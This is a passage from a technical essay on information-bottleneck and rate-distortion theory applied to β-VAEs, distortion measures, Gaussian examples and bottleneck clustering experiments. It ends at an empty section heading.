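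Halving the squared error now saves half a bit per value, whether the error was large or small. The product rule no longer applies, so λ and the variance have separate effects. Rybkin and colleagues found that λ = 1 gave the best generated images when the variance was learned. They see little need to tune λ unless someone wants a particular rate or a representation whose coordinates capture separate factors. Kim and Lee object that the variance should be chosen to maximise likelihood, while the best λ depends on what the model is for.

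Learning the variance replaces one arbitrary number with an estimate, so the data help determine how much of the input counts as noise. The decoder still assumes that errors are Gaussian, independent and equally large everywhere. If a network can reproduce its training images exactly, the best variance is zero and the loss falls without limit, so nothing counts as noise. Rybkin and colleagues found a single shared variance stable in practice, but with a separate variance for every pixel they had to impose a minimum standard deviation of about half the distance between neighbouring colour values, which is a chosen resolution, like the width of a bin.

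### When the decoder can do without the representation

T gets its content from the weakness of the decoder, so a strong enough decoder leaves T with none. An autoregressive decoder predicts an image one pixel at a time, using t and the pixels it has already produced. Any distribution over images factors into such steps, so a sufficiently large decoder of this kind can model the whole collection without using t. It then reaches the auto-decoding limit, with R = 0 and D = H(X).

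At λ = 1 this should only tie with the other points on the line, yet in practice the empty representation usually wins. Earlier researchers blamed the training process: at the start, T says little about the input, so the quickest way to improve the objective is to cut R to zero. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that even perfect training would usually end the same way. They interpret D + R as the length of a message that transmits t first and then whatever is needed to correct the decoder's prediction. Because the encoder picks t partly at random, the sender can let other data make the random choices, and the receiver can recover those data afterwards, so the sender gets some of the cost of t back. The expected length of the whole message is

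D + R = average of −log p_model(x) + average divergence of p(t|x) from p_model(t|x).

Here p_model is the distribution that m(t) and the decoder together define. If the decoder uses t, p_model(t|x) is generally too complicated for the encoder to match, and the mismatch lengthens the message. If the decoder ignores t, p_model(t|x) equals m(t), which the encoder can match exactly by ignoring the input. Alemi and colleagues trained one such model on handwritten digits at λ = 1.1 and measured a rate of 0.0004 nats, although the images it generated looked good.

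Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei argue that this failure comes from the variational method and not from the bottleneck itself. In the bottleneck itself, Bayes' rule fixes p(x|t) once the encoder is given, so there is no separate decoder that could learn to work without T. This difference matters when Y is a label, but it does little to prevent an empty T when Y is X, because an empty T then scores as well as any other under the bottleneck objective at β = 1 and best at any smaller β.

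Alemi and colleagues recommend setting λ below 1, which makes ignoring the representation less advantageous. Chen and colleagues instead use the failure deliberately. Whatever the decoder can model without t tends to stay out of T, so they propose a decoder that can model exactly the part of the input one wants to discard. For instance, a decoder that predicts each pixel from t and a small window of neighbouring pixels can model texture without t. The shape of an object extends beyond the window, so T has to carry it. They also describe the reverse case, in which the decoder sees only a coarse, heavily downsampled version of the earlier pixels. It can then model long-range patterns without t, and T must carry the fine detail. The choice of decoder therefore determines whether shape or texture counts as structure, even when the images and the objective are the same.

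### Two routes from the bottleneck to the β-VAE

Several authors nevertheless derive the β-VAE from the bottleneck, which seems hard to square with an objective that has no content. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, avoid writing Y = X. They number the data points from 1 to N and propose to maximise

I(T;X) − λ I(T;i),

where i is the number of the data point. The idea, which they compare to an earlier objective for clustering, is to keep information about the data while limiting how well T identifies the individual example. That sounds like a sensible way to separate general features from accidents.

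For an encoder that depends on i only through xᵢ, however, the two terms are the same quantity. Each index has probability 1/N, and p(t|i) = p(t|xᵢ), so

I(T;i) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ p(t|xᵢ) log [p(t|xᵢ)/p(t)].

(For a continuous T, the inner sum becomes an integral.) If the data points are all distinct, X takes each value xᵢ with probability 1/N, and writing out I(T;X) gives the same double sum. For example, if a collection of distinct photographs is all there is, knowing which photograph one has is equivalent to knowing what is in it. The objective is therefore (1 − λ) I(T;X), which is as trivial as before. Duplicates in the data don't change this, because the encoder treats identical inputs identically, so T carries no information about which duplicate was the input.

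Alemi and colleagues then maximise a lower bound on this objective. Replacing I(T;X) with its lower bound H(X) − D, and I(T;i) with its upper bound R, gives H(X) − D − λR. Maximising this is the same as training a β-VAE.

*Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) derives the same formula from the ordinary bottleneck, as part of a method that adds multiplicative noise to a network's activations. Maximising I(T;Y) is equivalent to minimising H(Y|T), so the bottleneck can be written as minimising H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T). The paper replaces the first term with the log loss of a decoder that predicts Y, and the second with the divergence of the encoder from a model of p(t). The lecture slides *CS 103* (2019) add the last step, which is that if the task is reconstruction (y = x), the resulting loss is that of a VAE with an extra coefficient on the divergence.

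Both derivations are correct, but they replace exact terms with bounds, which hides the fact that the exact objective is empty when Y = X. Tightening the bounds helps when Y is a label, because the exact objective is then worth optimising, but it has the opposite effect when Y = X. Alemi and colleagues (2016) suggest using the exact p(t) instead of m(t) and looking for tighter bounds on I(T;X), but if both bounds became exact, G_q and G_m would vanish and leave only (1 − λ) I(T;X).

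### A principled motive or a chosen likelihood

One argument for the bottleneck reading is that it accounts for a variable weight on the rate, which the usual theory of the VAE does not. That theory starts from a generative model, in which m(t) produces a representation and the decoder turns it into data. The encoder only approximates the model's p(t|x). This justifies λ = 1, where −(D + R) is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-likelihood of the data, but gives no reason for any other weight. The paper that introduced the β-VAE appeals to neuroscience instead. The bottleneck starts from the encoder, treats the decoder and m(t) as approximations, and includes a variable weight on the rate as part of the method. Alemi and colleagues (2016) call this a "principled motivation" for the β-VAE and hope that it will help in choosing the weight. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei add that with a finite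 sample, the best β in the bottleneck is the one that balances accuracy against overfitting, and they suggest that the same may hold for the VAE.

On the other reading, a β-VAE is lossy compression with the decoder's log loss as its distortion measure. This explains more of how such models behave, including why λ and the variance of a Gaussian decoder are interchangeable, why a wider or narrower window changes what T contains, and why a strong decoder leaves T empty. None of these follows from (1 − β) I(X;T). The bottleneck explains why one would penalize the rate, but when Y = X it does not determine which information T should keep.

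Unlike a distortion measure that someone simply picks, a likelihood can be tested against data. If a Gaussian decoder has a variance of 1/2 and the actual errors are fifty times smaller, its held-out likelihood will be poor, and a better-calibrated decoder will score higher. In that sense the noise model is a hypothesis about the input and not only the user's preference. But likelihood depends on the distribution that the model assigns to the inputs, and as Chen and colleagues note, many models with quite different representations define the same distribution. In the switch and coin example, a model can store either bit in T and let the decoder generate the other at random, and no amount of data would distinguish the two versions.

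## How much the distortion measure decides: theorems and a Gaussian example

The decoder of a β-VAE comes from a small family, such as Gaussians with one shared variance. Rate-distortion theory allows far more freedom because the distortion d(x,t) can be any table of values, so one can make any encoder optimal by choosing d to suit it.

### A distortion measure for every encoder

Rate-distortion theory usually starts from d and finds the encoder. To go the other way, take any encoder p(t|x), compute how often it uses each t overall, and solve the formula for the optimal encoder for d:

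d(x,t) = −(1/β) log [p(t|x)/p(t)] + c(x).

Here c(x) can be any function of the input. It adds the same amount to the distortion of every t available for x, so it never affects which t is best. Substituting this d into the formula gives back the original encoder.

That alone does not prove that no other encoder does better. Let w(t|x) be any rival. Under this d, the rival's rate plus β times its average distortion comes to

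β · (average of c(x)) + Σₜ w(t) D[w(x|t) ‖ p(x|t)].

The first term is the same for every encoder. The second is an average of divergences, so it is never negative, and it is zero for the original encoder. So no other encoder can do better than the original, regardless of what information T contains.

By Bayes' rule, p(t|x)/p(t) equals p(x|t)/p(x), so d is also −(1/β) log p(x|t) plus a function of x. The first term is the log loss of the decoder that matches the encoder, divided by β. Brekelmans and colleagues derive the same relation through hypothesis testing, where −d is a log likelihood ratio between two distributions over t, one that depends on x and one that does not. As β rises from 0 to 1, the encoder moves from the distribution that does not depend on x to the one that does.

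Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, needed this result for a practical question. They wanted to know when a sender can put a signal straight onto a noisy channel, with no coding, and still do as well as the best code. Suppose that T carries some information about X. The encoder then attains the rate-distortion function at its own level of distortion if and only if

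d(x,t) = −c₂ log p(x|t) + d₀(x),

where c₂ is positive and d₀ is arbitrary. (If T carries no information, every measure satisfies the condition. If the encoder never uses t for x, the formula makes that cost infinite.) Gastpar and colleagues add that this part of their paper was not new, because an earlier work had set it as a problem without an explicit proof.

The best-known examples of uncoded transmission involve familiar measures. Sending a Gaussian signal through Gaussian noise is optimal under squared error, and sending fair bits through a channel that sometimes flips them is optimal if one counts wrong bits. But for any source, channel and simple code, one can write down a measure that makes the whole system optimal. An earlier version of the paper, *To Code, Or Not To Code* (2001), does this for a source and noise that both follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially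 on either side of zero. With the parameters used there, the typical noise is a third of the typical signal. The resulting measure is absolute error plus a correction that depends on the sizes of x and t. For values well away from zero, the distortion is about 2/3 when the estimate is one unit too large and about 4/3 when it is one unit too small. Gastpar and colleagues saw no straightforward answer to whether such a measure is meaningful in practice. In their view, that depends on the physical objectives.

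The same construction applies to the source made of a switch and a coin. For an encoder that records the coin with a 10 percent error rate, with β = 1 and c(x) chosen so that a correct record has zero distortion, the formula gives a distortion of log₂ 9, or about 3.17, when t differs from the coin, regardless of the switch. For an encoder that records the switch with the same error rate, the formula gives the same values with the switch in place of the coin. Each encoder is optimal under a distortion measure that counts only errors in the variable that encoder records.

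Choosing the relevance variable freely permits nearly as much. If X is discrete and T is a fixed function f(X), we can also set Y = f(X). The encoder is then optimal for every β above 1, because it sits at the corner of the plot that Kolchinsky and colleagues studied.

Being optimal for some distortion measure is no evidence that an encoder has found structure, because the encoder that records the coin is also optimal for some measure. Optimality can be evidence only if there is a reason to choose the measure that does not depend on the encoder. The theorem's measures usually lack such a reason. They contain p(x|t), so they depend on the statistics of the source and would change if the switch were on more often or the noise grew. Squared error, by contrast, has the same formula for every source.

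### Whether log loss is the neutral choice

Information theorists have offered several general reasons to prefer log loss when every distortion measure is available.

One is that log loss can do the work of any other measure if the decoder has to choose from a suitable list of distributions, as No and Weissman proved. Their proof uses the same algebra as the inverse theorem, and the source that emits −2, −1, 1 or 2 shows how it works. With the optimal encoder for squared error at β = 0.5, an output of 1.5 leaves these probabilities for the input:

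| Input | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given t = 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.499 |

Suppose that a decoder may use only this distribution or its mirror image. Choosing the wrong one raises the log loss by 3 nats if the true input is 1 and by 6 nats if it is 2. The increases in squared error are twice as large, at 6 and 12. Log loss therefore ranks codes on this list as squared error does, but only because the list was computed from squared error. With a list computed from (|x| − |t|)², log loss would instead favour codes that preserve the magnitude. The theorem shows how much log loss can express, but it does not show that log loss is neutral.

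No and Weissman also show that log loss places few constraints on a description when the decoder is unrestricted. Suppose a sender transmits a short message to one receiver and an extra message to another, who reads both. In general, the short message wastes some bits for the second receiver, because the best coarse description is not always the beginning of the best fine one. If the first receiver uses log loss, no bits are wasted, whatever distortion measure the second receiver uses. The sender can use any part of the second receiver's description as the short message, because under log loss every bit about X reduces the loss by one bit. The first receiver's log loss is therefore compatible with any choice of which information about X matters.

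Another argument starts from requirements that a good measure should meet. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities. Each proper scoring rule has a corresponding Bregman divergence, the expected penalty for forecasting q when the truth is p. Examples include the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, ask which of these divergences stay the same when one merges outcomes whose difference is irrelevant.

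Suppose that three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 under one hypothesis and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 under another. The second and third outcomes are equally informative about which hypothesis is true, so no information about the hypothesis is lost by merging them into one outcome, with probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays at 0.32 bits, but the squared distance rises from 0.135 to 0.18. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences that such mergers always leave unchanged. With two outcomes there is nothing to merge, and many other Bregman divergences meet the condition, including squared distance. *Vector Gaussian CEO Problem Under Logarithmic Loss and Applications* (2018) describes a related result by Jiao and colleagues.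 If the value of side information is measured by how much it reduces the best achievable loss, then under mild conditions and with more than two outcomes, that value must be mutual information and the loss must be log loss.

Harremoës and Tishby (2007) apply this kind of reasoning to the bottleneck in *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure*. They show that using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distortion measure gives the bottleneck properties that no other divergence would, and in that sense they consider the method unique.

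This is a good reason for the bottleneck to compare predictions about Y with that divergence, but it helps much less when Y is X. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, shows that insensitivity to irrelevant distinctions is equivalent to a property called locality. A score is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) identifies log loss as the only proper score that is local. A local score therefore ignores how near outcomes are to each other. When the outcomes are the inputs themselves, the locality requirement that singles out log loss also makes all encoders of equal rate tie.

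Whether to accept the requirement depends on the problem. Harremoës stresses that such conditions matter to different degrees in information theory, statistics, thermodynamics and finance, and often fail. The conditions are reasonable for category labels, where the wrong labels have no order. For temperatures or pixel values, most users want a measure that violates them. The 2018 paper on Bregman divergences shows instead that holding down the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the bottleneck also limits a class of other divergences. This protects someone who is unsure how to score predictions about Y, but they still have to choose Y.

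### Conditional entropy and the part that depends on d

Xu and colleagues use conditional entropy as a common scale on which to compare distortion measures. For a given measure d and a budget D, let E_d(D) be the largest conditional entropy H(X|T) that any encoder can leave while keeping its average distortion within the budget. Since the rate is H(X) − H(X|T), the lowest rate is

R(D) = H(X) − E_d(D).

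The source contributes H(X), or the differential entropy if X is continuous. The distortion measure affects the rate only through E_d(D), the amount of uncertainty it allows. If the distortion is conditional entropy, E_d(D) is D, and the formula gives the familiar straight line.

For a single Gaussian variable with variance s and squared error, the tolerated uncertainty is that of a Gaussian error with variance D, which is ½ log₂(2πeD). The variable's own entropy is ½ log₂(2πes), and subtracting gives

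R(D) = ½ log₂(s/D) bits, for D up to s.

Xu and colleagues also use the inverse theorem to construct examples. They start from a convenient family of distributions for X given T, find a fixed distortion measure in the logarithm of that family, and then check that the encoder is optimal for it. The method recovers known results, such as the Gaussian case, and yields some new ones, including an exact rate for a distribution over the whole numbers under a measure that involves divisibility. They aim to find pairs of sources and measures that allow an exact solution, whether or not anyone has a use for the measure.

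### Two Gaussian coordinates and a change of units

Suppose that X consists of two independent Gaussian measurements with variances 9 and 1, and that the distortion is the sum of their squared errors. If D₁ and D₂ are the errors allowed in each, the total rate is

½ log₂(9/D₁) + ½ log₂(1/D₂).

Lowering D₁ by a small amount δ costs about δ/(2D₁) nats, and likewise for D₂. If the two errors differ, one can lower the rate by allowing a little more of the smaller error and a little less of the larger. At the optimum the errors are therefore equal, except that no coordinate needs an error above its own variance, which the decoder achieves by always guessing the mean. Let θ be the common error. A coordinate with variance s then receives

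½ log₂(s/θ) bits if s is above θ, and nothing otherwise.

Information theorists call this rule reverse water-filling and θ the water level. With θ at 1, the first coordinate gets ½ log₂ 9, or 1.58 bits, and the second gets none. An engineer would conclude that the first coordinate is structure and the second is small enough to drop.

Recording the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, raises its variance to 100. The table gives the allocation at θ = 9 and at the value of θ that keeps the total rate the same as before.

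| Variances | Water level θ | Bits for the first | Bits for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 9 and 100 | 9 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 9 and 100 | 11.1 | 0 | 1.58 |

The change of units reverses which coordinate is better to encode under squared error, even though it is invertible and leaves every encoder's mutual information unchanged. Suppose one encoder uses 1.58 bits on the first coordinate and another uses 1.58 bits on the second. Their total squared errors are 2 and 9.1 in the original units, and 101 and 20.1 in the new units. Both encoders reduce log loss by 1.58 bits in either set of units, so they cannot be distinguished by log loss.

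Using the product of the two errors instead of their sum makes the comparison between encoders independent of units, because changing units multiplies every product by the same factor. Xu and colleagues discuss a version of this for Gaussian vectors, in which the budget applies to the determinant of the error covariance, a measure of the volume of the error. But the two encoders above then tie, with a product of 1 each in the original units and 100 each in the new ones. For Gaussian errors, fixing the volume is equivalent to fixing the conditional entropy, so log loss produces the same tie.

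Another common remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Both variances are then 1 whatever the original units, and the two coordinates receive the same number of bits at every water level. If T may hold only a single noisy number, it can record either coordinate, or any weighted sum of the two, equally well. Standardising treats all coordinates as equally important, including one that contains only sensor noise.

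The problem is obvious when variables have different units, such as grams and metres, but it remains when they share a unit. All the pixels of a photograph are on one scale, and squared error still depends on whether their values represent brightness or its logarithm.

### Noise in place of units

The Gaussian bottleneck replaces units with noise. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues solved it in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2005). Keep the two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and let the relevance variable be a noisy copy of the input, Y = X + noise, with independent Gaussian noise on each coordinate. For a coordinate with variance s and noise variance n, the share of variance that X and Y have in common is ρ² = s/(s + n). Putting this share into the earlier formula from Park and colleagues shows that the encoder starts to keep the coordinate when β exceeds

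1/ρ² = 1 + n/s,

and from there on spends

I(X;T) = ½ log₂ [(s/n)(β − 1)] bits on it.

The share is the same in both directions, so the threshold would not change if X were the noisy copy and Y the clean signal, as when someone removes noise of known strength.

Multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies both s and n by 100 and leaves n/s unchanged, so units have no effect here. The choice of noise has a large effect, and the table shows four choices for the same input.

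| Noise on the first and second coordinates | First enters at β | Second enters at β | Bits at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.11 | 2 | 1.08 and 0 |
| 9 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 and 1.16 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 1.0001 | 1.001 | 6.07 and 4.48 |
| 0.009 and 0.0001 | 1.001 | 1.0001 | 4.48 and 6.14 |

At β = 1.5, the bottleneck keeps the first coordinate and drops the second in the first row. It does the reverse in the second row, although X has the same distribution in both.

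The last two rows show the approach to Y = X and the collapse derived earlier. Every threshold falls to 1, so the range of β over which the encoder keeps one coordinate and drops the other shrinks to zero. But the choice of noise still affects how the rate is divided between the coordinates. When the encoder keeps both, their rates differ by half the logarithm of the ratio between their values of s/n, regardless of β or the overall strength of the noise. The first coordinate always receives 1.58 bits more than the second when the noise is equal, and 1.66 bits fewer when the noise is in the ratio 90 to 1. There is no single limit as Y approaches X, because the allocation depends on the proportions in which the noise vanishes.

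The bottleneck allocates ½ log₂ [(s/n)(β − 1)] bits to each coordinate, and reverse water-filling, which minimizes squared error, allocates ½ log₂(s/θ). If every coordinate has the same noise n, however small, the two allocations are identical when β = 1 + n/θ. Adding a trace of equal noise to every coordinate to make the bottleneck well behaved therefore amounts to choosing squared error in the current units. Unequal noise corresponds to squared error with each coordinate weighted by 1/n.

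For correlated coordinates, Chechik and colleagues found that the optimal representation is a noisy linear projection of the input. As β rises, the projection adds directions one at a time, in order of how much information each shares with Y. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn, 2023) solves versions of the problem that replace mutual information with measures of dependence based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences. It finds a similar series of transitions, so the stepwise pattern does not depend on using Shannon's measure of information. All of these versions still need a joint distribution of X and Y.

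The noise level now plays the role that the choice of units played before. The main advantage of the bottleneck is that a noise level can be measured in some cases. A laboratory can point a camera at a grey card and measure how much each pixel fluctuates, whereas no measurement could show that millimetres are the right unit for comparing a length with a weight. But if someone chose n only to make the mathematics work, it is no better justified than a weight in a distortion measure.

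### Principal components and linear VAEs

Real measurements are usually correlated, but squared error does not change when the axes are rotated, so one can rotate to axes along which the measurements are uncorrelated and apply reverse water-filling there. These axes are the principal components, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the components with the largest variances and drops the rest. Reverse water-filling keeps the same ones first and also determines how precisely to record each. Both methods depend on the units. In the two-coordinate example above, switching from centimetres to millimetres changes the leading component from the first coordinate to the second.

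A β-VAE whose encoder and decoder are linear does much the same thing. Suppose that its decoder has a fixed variance C and that the data are Gaussian. For a component with variance s and squared error D, the part of the objective that depends on the encoder is

D/(2C) + (λ/2) ln(s/D),

which is lowest at D = λC. The water level is therefore the product of λ and the decoder variance. With λ = 1 and C = 1, the network spends 1.58 bits on the first coordinate and leaves the second out of T. The units of C alone determine whether that verdict survives a change of scale. If one multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and leaves C at 1, the first coordinate still gets 1.58 bits, but the second now gets 3.32.

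This calculation explains the collapsed coordinates that Lucas and colleagues studied in linear VAEs. With λ = 1, encoding a component whose variance is below the assumed noise variance would increase the rate more than it would reduce the distortion, so the corresponding part of T carries no information even after perfect training.

Even when the decoder learns its variance, the choice of units can determine which coordinate is treated as signal. Suppose T is a single number, λ is 1, and the decoder learns one variance that both coordinates share. In the original units, the model can fit the data exactly with a noise variance of 1 and a T that adds a variance of 8 to the first coordinate. This treats the first coordinate as signal plus noise and the second as pure noise. In the new units, the model can fit exactly with a noise variance of 9 and a T that adds 91 to the second coordinate,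 which reverses the roles. Both models assign the correct distribution to the data, so no amount of held-out data would give a reason to reject either.

If the decoder learns a separate variance for each coordinate, units no longer matter, but the tie comes back. The best variance for a coordinate is its squared error D, and the objective for that coordinate becomes

½ ln(2πeD) + (λ/2) ln(s/D).

At λ = 1 the two D terms cancel, and the coordinate contributes ½ ln(2πes) to the objective regardless of what T records about it. When λ is below 1, the objective falls without limit as D shrinks, and when λ is above 1, it is lowest when T records nothing. This decoder can match the true distribution of the input given T, which removes the restriction that distinguished one encoder from another.

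### What survives a change of measure

Some properties of a source are the same for a wide range of distortion measures. The simplest example is that, for a discrete input, the rate approaches H(X) as the permitted distortion goes to zero, under any measure that assigns zero distortion to an exact copy and positive distortion to everything else. The choice among these measures affects the order in which details should be discarded, but not the rate needed to keep them all.

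Continuous inputs have a counterpart. When the water level is below both variances, the two Gaussian coordinates need a total of

log₂(1/θ) + 1.58 bits

in the original units and log₂(1/θ) + 4.91 bits in the new ones. The change of units added a constant, log₂ 10, and left the growth alone. Halving the typical error in each coordinate divides θ by four, and so adds 2 bits in either case, one for each coordinate.

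Replacing squared error with absolute error also changes the rate by only a constant when the error is small. The formula that Xu and colleagues use subtracts the largest entropy the error can have under each measure. Under squared error, this is log₂(4.13ε) bits, where ε is the root mean square error. Under absolute error, it is log₂(5.44ε) bits, where ε is the mean absolute error. For a variable with a smooth density, the two rates differ by about 0.4 bits at small ε, and both grow by 1 bit each time ε halves.

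The number of bits added per halving is Rényi's information dimension of the source. One can also find it by dividing the space into bins and measuring how many bits the entropy of the bin number gains when the bin width halves. The dimension is 2 for a variable with a smooth density in the plane and 1 for a point on a curve in the plane, even if the data file stores two numbers for every point. The dimension need not be a whole number. A sensor that reads exactly zero 70 percent of the time, and otherwise returns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has a dimension of 0.3. Kawabata and Dembo, in *The Rate-Distortion Dimension of Sets and Measures* (1994), proved that the growth of the rate at small distortion gives the information dimension when the distortion measure is a power of a distance.

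This limits what the choice of measure can do. Suppose noiseless photographs show one object on a turntable, and the image depends smoothly on the angle. Each photograph may contain 12,288 numbers, but the information dimension is 1, and it would still come out as 1 under squared error, absolute error or a smooth, reversible adjustment of the contrast. The result also shows that an admissible measure needs some notion of nearness that roughly agrees with ordinary distance. Encryption destroys that agreement, and a measure that counts errors in only one of two coordinates gives a dimension of 1 where squared error gives 2.

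The distortion measure therefore doesn't decide everything. For data that lie exactly on a curve or surface, almost any sensible distance gives the same number of dimensions. And once the measure is fixed, the source determines which components lie above the water level. But the measure does decide what to drop at a moderate rate, which is the question most users have. In the Gaussian example, rescaling one coordinate reversed the answer.

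The dimension also doesn't distinguish noise from structure. If the camera adds even slight independent noise to every pixel, the photographs no longer lie on a curve, and their information dimension jumps from 1 to 12,288. At very small distortion, a description has to record the noise in every pixel, so noise affects the growth rate in the same way as the angle does.

One could instead look at the rate at larger distortions. Take a long, thin cloud of points, with a standard deviation of 1 along its length and 0.01 across it. Under squared error, halving the typical error adds 1 bit until the error reaches 0.01, and 2 bits from then on. The rate curve bends at the thickness of the cloud, so the seemingly natural choice to treat everything below the bend as noise depends on how the axes are scaled. Multiplying the short axis by 10 moves the bend to 0.1. Multiplying it by 100 makes the cloud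 round, and the rate then grows by 2 bits per halving from the start.

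## Experiments with clustering and autoencoders

Clustering is a simple test of whether an objective can find structure without labels. Most people can pick out three well-separated clumps in a scatter plot, and a method that compresses each point to a cluster number should recover them.

In *Geometric Clustering using the Information Bottleneck method*, Still, Bialek and Bottou (2003) applied the bottleneck to clustering points by location. They numbered the data points, used the number as the input and the location as the relevance variable, and looked for low-rate cluster labels that preserve information about location. If no two points coincide, the number and the location determine each other, so this is equivalent to the case Y = X. Still and colleagues recognized that the problem therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and they stressed that this is a matter of principle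 rather than a fault of any algorithm.

When each point belongs to exactly one cluster, the information that the labels carry about location equals the entropy of the labels. With 2,500 points and four clusters, the maximum is 2 bits, and any split into four groups of 625 points reaches it, even a random one.

Still and colleagues proposed using the algorithm's starting point to choose among these solutions. They placed the cluster centres at random, put a smooth bump around each one, and iterated the bottleneck equations. For β above 1, they claimed, the algorithm ends at a solution of k-means, the standard method that assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points. They tested the algorithm on 2,500 points from four Gaussians in the plane. With wide enough starting bumps, all 1,000 random starts reached the best solution, against 75.8 percent for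 ordinary k-means. In twenty dimensions the figures were about 80 and 38 percent. However, they judged solutions by the entropy of the labels, and randomly assigning the points to four equal groups would have scored at least as well.

Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, traced the k-means result to an algebraic error in the 2003 derivation. In the exact equations, a cluster's distribution over locations becomes a set of spikes at the data points after one iteration. The derivation dropped the factor that produces the spikes, so the distribution stayed a smooth bump around the cluster's centre. Every later iteration then used the distance from each point to each centre, as k-means does, but those distances are not available to the bottleneck.

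Working out the correct update shows how little geometry is left. Let p(c|i) be the probability that point i belongs to cluster c. For distinct points, one round of the bottleneck equations gives

p_new(c|i) ∝ p(c)^(1−β) p(c|i)^β.

This formula does not include locations. The starting bumps affect the first assignment, and after that each point's assignment sharpens by itself, with a bias towards the smaller clusters. At β = 1 nothing changes. No step moves the centres towards the clumps. The 2003 algorithm may still be a useful variant of k-means, but its good clusters came from the distances that the error introduced.

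### Smoothing each point

Strouse and Schwab repaired the method by replacing each exact location with a Gaussian cloud of width s. The relevance variable is now a location drawn from the cloud, and the divergence between two points, which was infinite before, becomes

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2s²) nats.

Two points one unit apart differ by 0.5 nats if s is 1 and by 50 nats if s is 0.1. Y is again the noisy copy X + noise from the Gaussian example, with equal noise in every direction, so this again amounts to choosing squared distance in the current units. Strouse and Schwab say explicitly that the geometry has to come from outside and can enter only through the joint distribution of X and Y.

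They also replaced the rate I(X;T) with the entropy H(T). This variant, the deterministic information bottleneck, puts each point in exactly one cluster and uses as few clusters as it can, whereas the ordinary bottleneck uses all the clusters it is allowed. The change would not have helped without the smoothing, because for hard clusters of exact locations, I(T;X) equals H(T) and the objective is (1 − β) H(T).

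To choose the number of clusters, Strouse and Schwab looked for solutions that stay optimal over a wide range of β. On a plot of the information about location against H(T), the slope at each solution is 1/β, so a solution that is best from β_min to β_max makes a kink in the curve, with an angle of

θ = 90° − arctan(β_min) − arctan(1/β_max).

A clustering that is best from β = 2 to β = 20 has a kink of about 24 degrees, while one that is best only from β = 5 to β = 6 has a kink of less than 2 degrees.

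They tried this on four artificial data sets, and the table gives the number of clusters with the largest kink.

| Data | Small s | Large s |
|---|---|---|
| Three evenly spaced clusters | Three | Three |
| Three clusters, two of them close together | Three (s = 2) | Two (s = 8) |
| Five unevenly spaced clusters | Five (s = 1 and 2) | Two (s = 8) |
| A single Gaussian blob | None stands out | None stands out |

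Two and three clusters did about equally well on the second data set at s = 4. For the evenly spaced clusters, three labels kept nearly all the available information about location. Every three-cluster solution was the same, while the four-cluster solutions differed in how they cut one of the real clusters in half.

### Stability as a sign of structure

If we accept the metric, stability across β and s seems a reasonable sign of structure. The same procedure found three clusters in one data set and none in the blob, so the settings alone did not determine the result. The range of s over which a clustering does better than the alternatives depends on the size of the gaps between clumps relative to the clumps themselves, which is a property of the data.

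A single value of s means little, however. If every coordinate of the second data set is multiplied by 4, s = 8 selects three clusters instead of two, because it now has the effect that s = 2 had before. The ratio between the largest and smallest s that select three clusters stays the same. Stretching only one axis would generally change that ratio and could also change the number of clusters. The uneven data sets also contain more than one reasonable grouping, and s determines which one the method reports. I don't see this as a defect, since someone looking at the plot could also count two or three clumps, but the user has to specify which scale matters to get a single answer.

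The kink angle is only one of several possible measures of a clustering's stability. A clustering that is best from β = 20 to β = 400 covers a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 10 for one that is best from 2 to 20, but its kink angle is smaller, at under 3 degrees. A stable cluster may also be meaningless. If a sensor displays the result of a coin flip as a reading near 0 or near 10, the readings form two clusters as stable as any that a switch could produce.

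The smoothing width s also affects how much a cluster's shape matters. When s is small and the clusters are equal in size, Strouse and Schwab's boundary between two clusters matches that of a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster. In their one example with an elongated cluster next to a round one, increasing s moved the boundary towards that of k-means, which does not account for shape. They warn that this need not happen in general.

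Still and Bialek took a different approach to the number of clusters and treated sampling error as the noise. They start from the observation that rate-distortion theory has no best number of clusters, because more clusters always allow a lower distortion. In a finite sample, though, part of the measured information about Y is accidental. If Y has K bins, the sample has N observations and there are N_c hard clusters, the excess is about

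K N_c/(2N ln 2) bits.

Subtracting the correction gives a curve that can peak at a particular number of clusters. One test used 50 objects of five types, with 100 bins for Y. With one observation per bin for each object, the correction was 0.014 bits per cluster and the curve peaked at four clusters. With more data, it peaked at five, the true number. The method also correctly found a single cluster in data from one Gaussian.

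This needs no distance between inputs, but it does need a second variable. Still, Bialek and Bottou expected that clustering by location would require knowing the resolution at which to look at the data, or estimating it from the sample size. Still and Bialek also tried points scattered around a ring, which has no clumps. The number of clusters grew with the sample size and levelled off at about 25, half the number of bins they had used for the input. This fits their stated aim of finding the largest number of clusters that a sample can support, whether or not a true number exists.

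### One autoencoder at four settings

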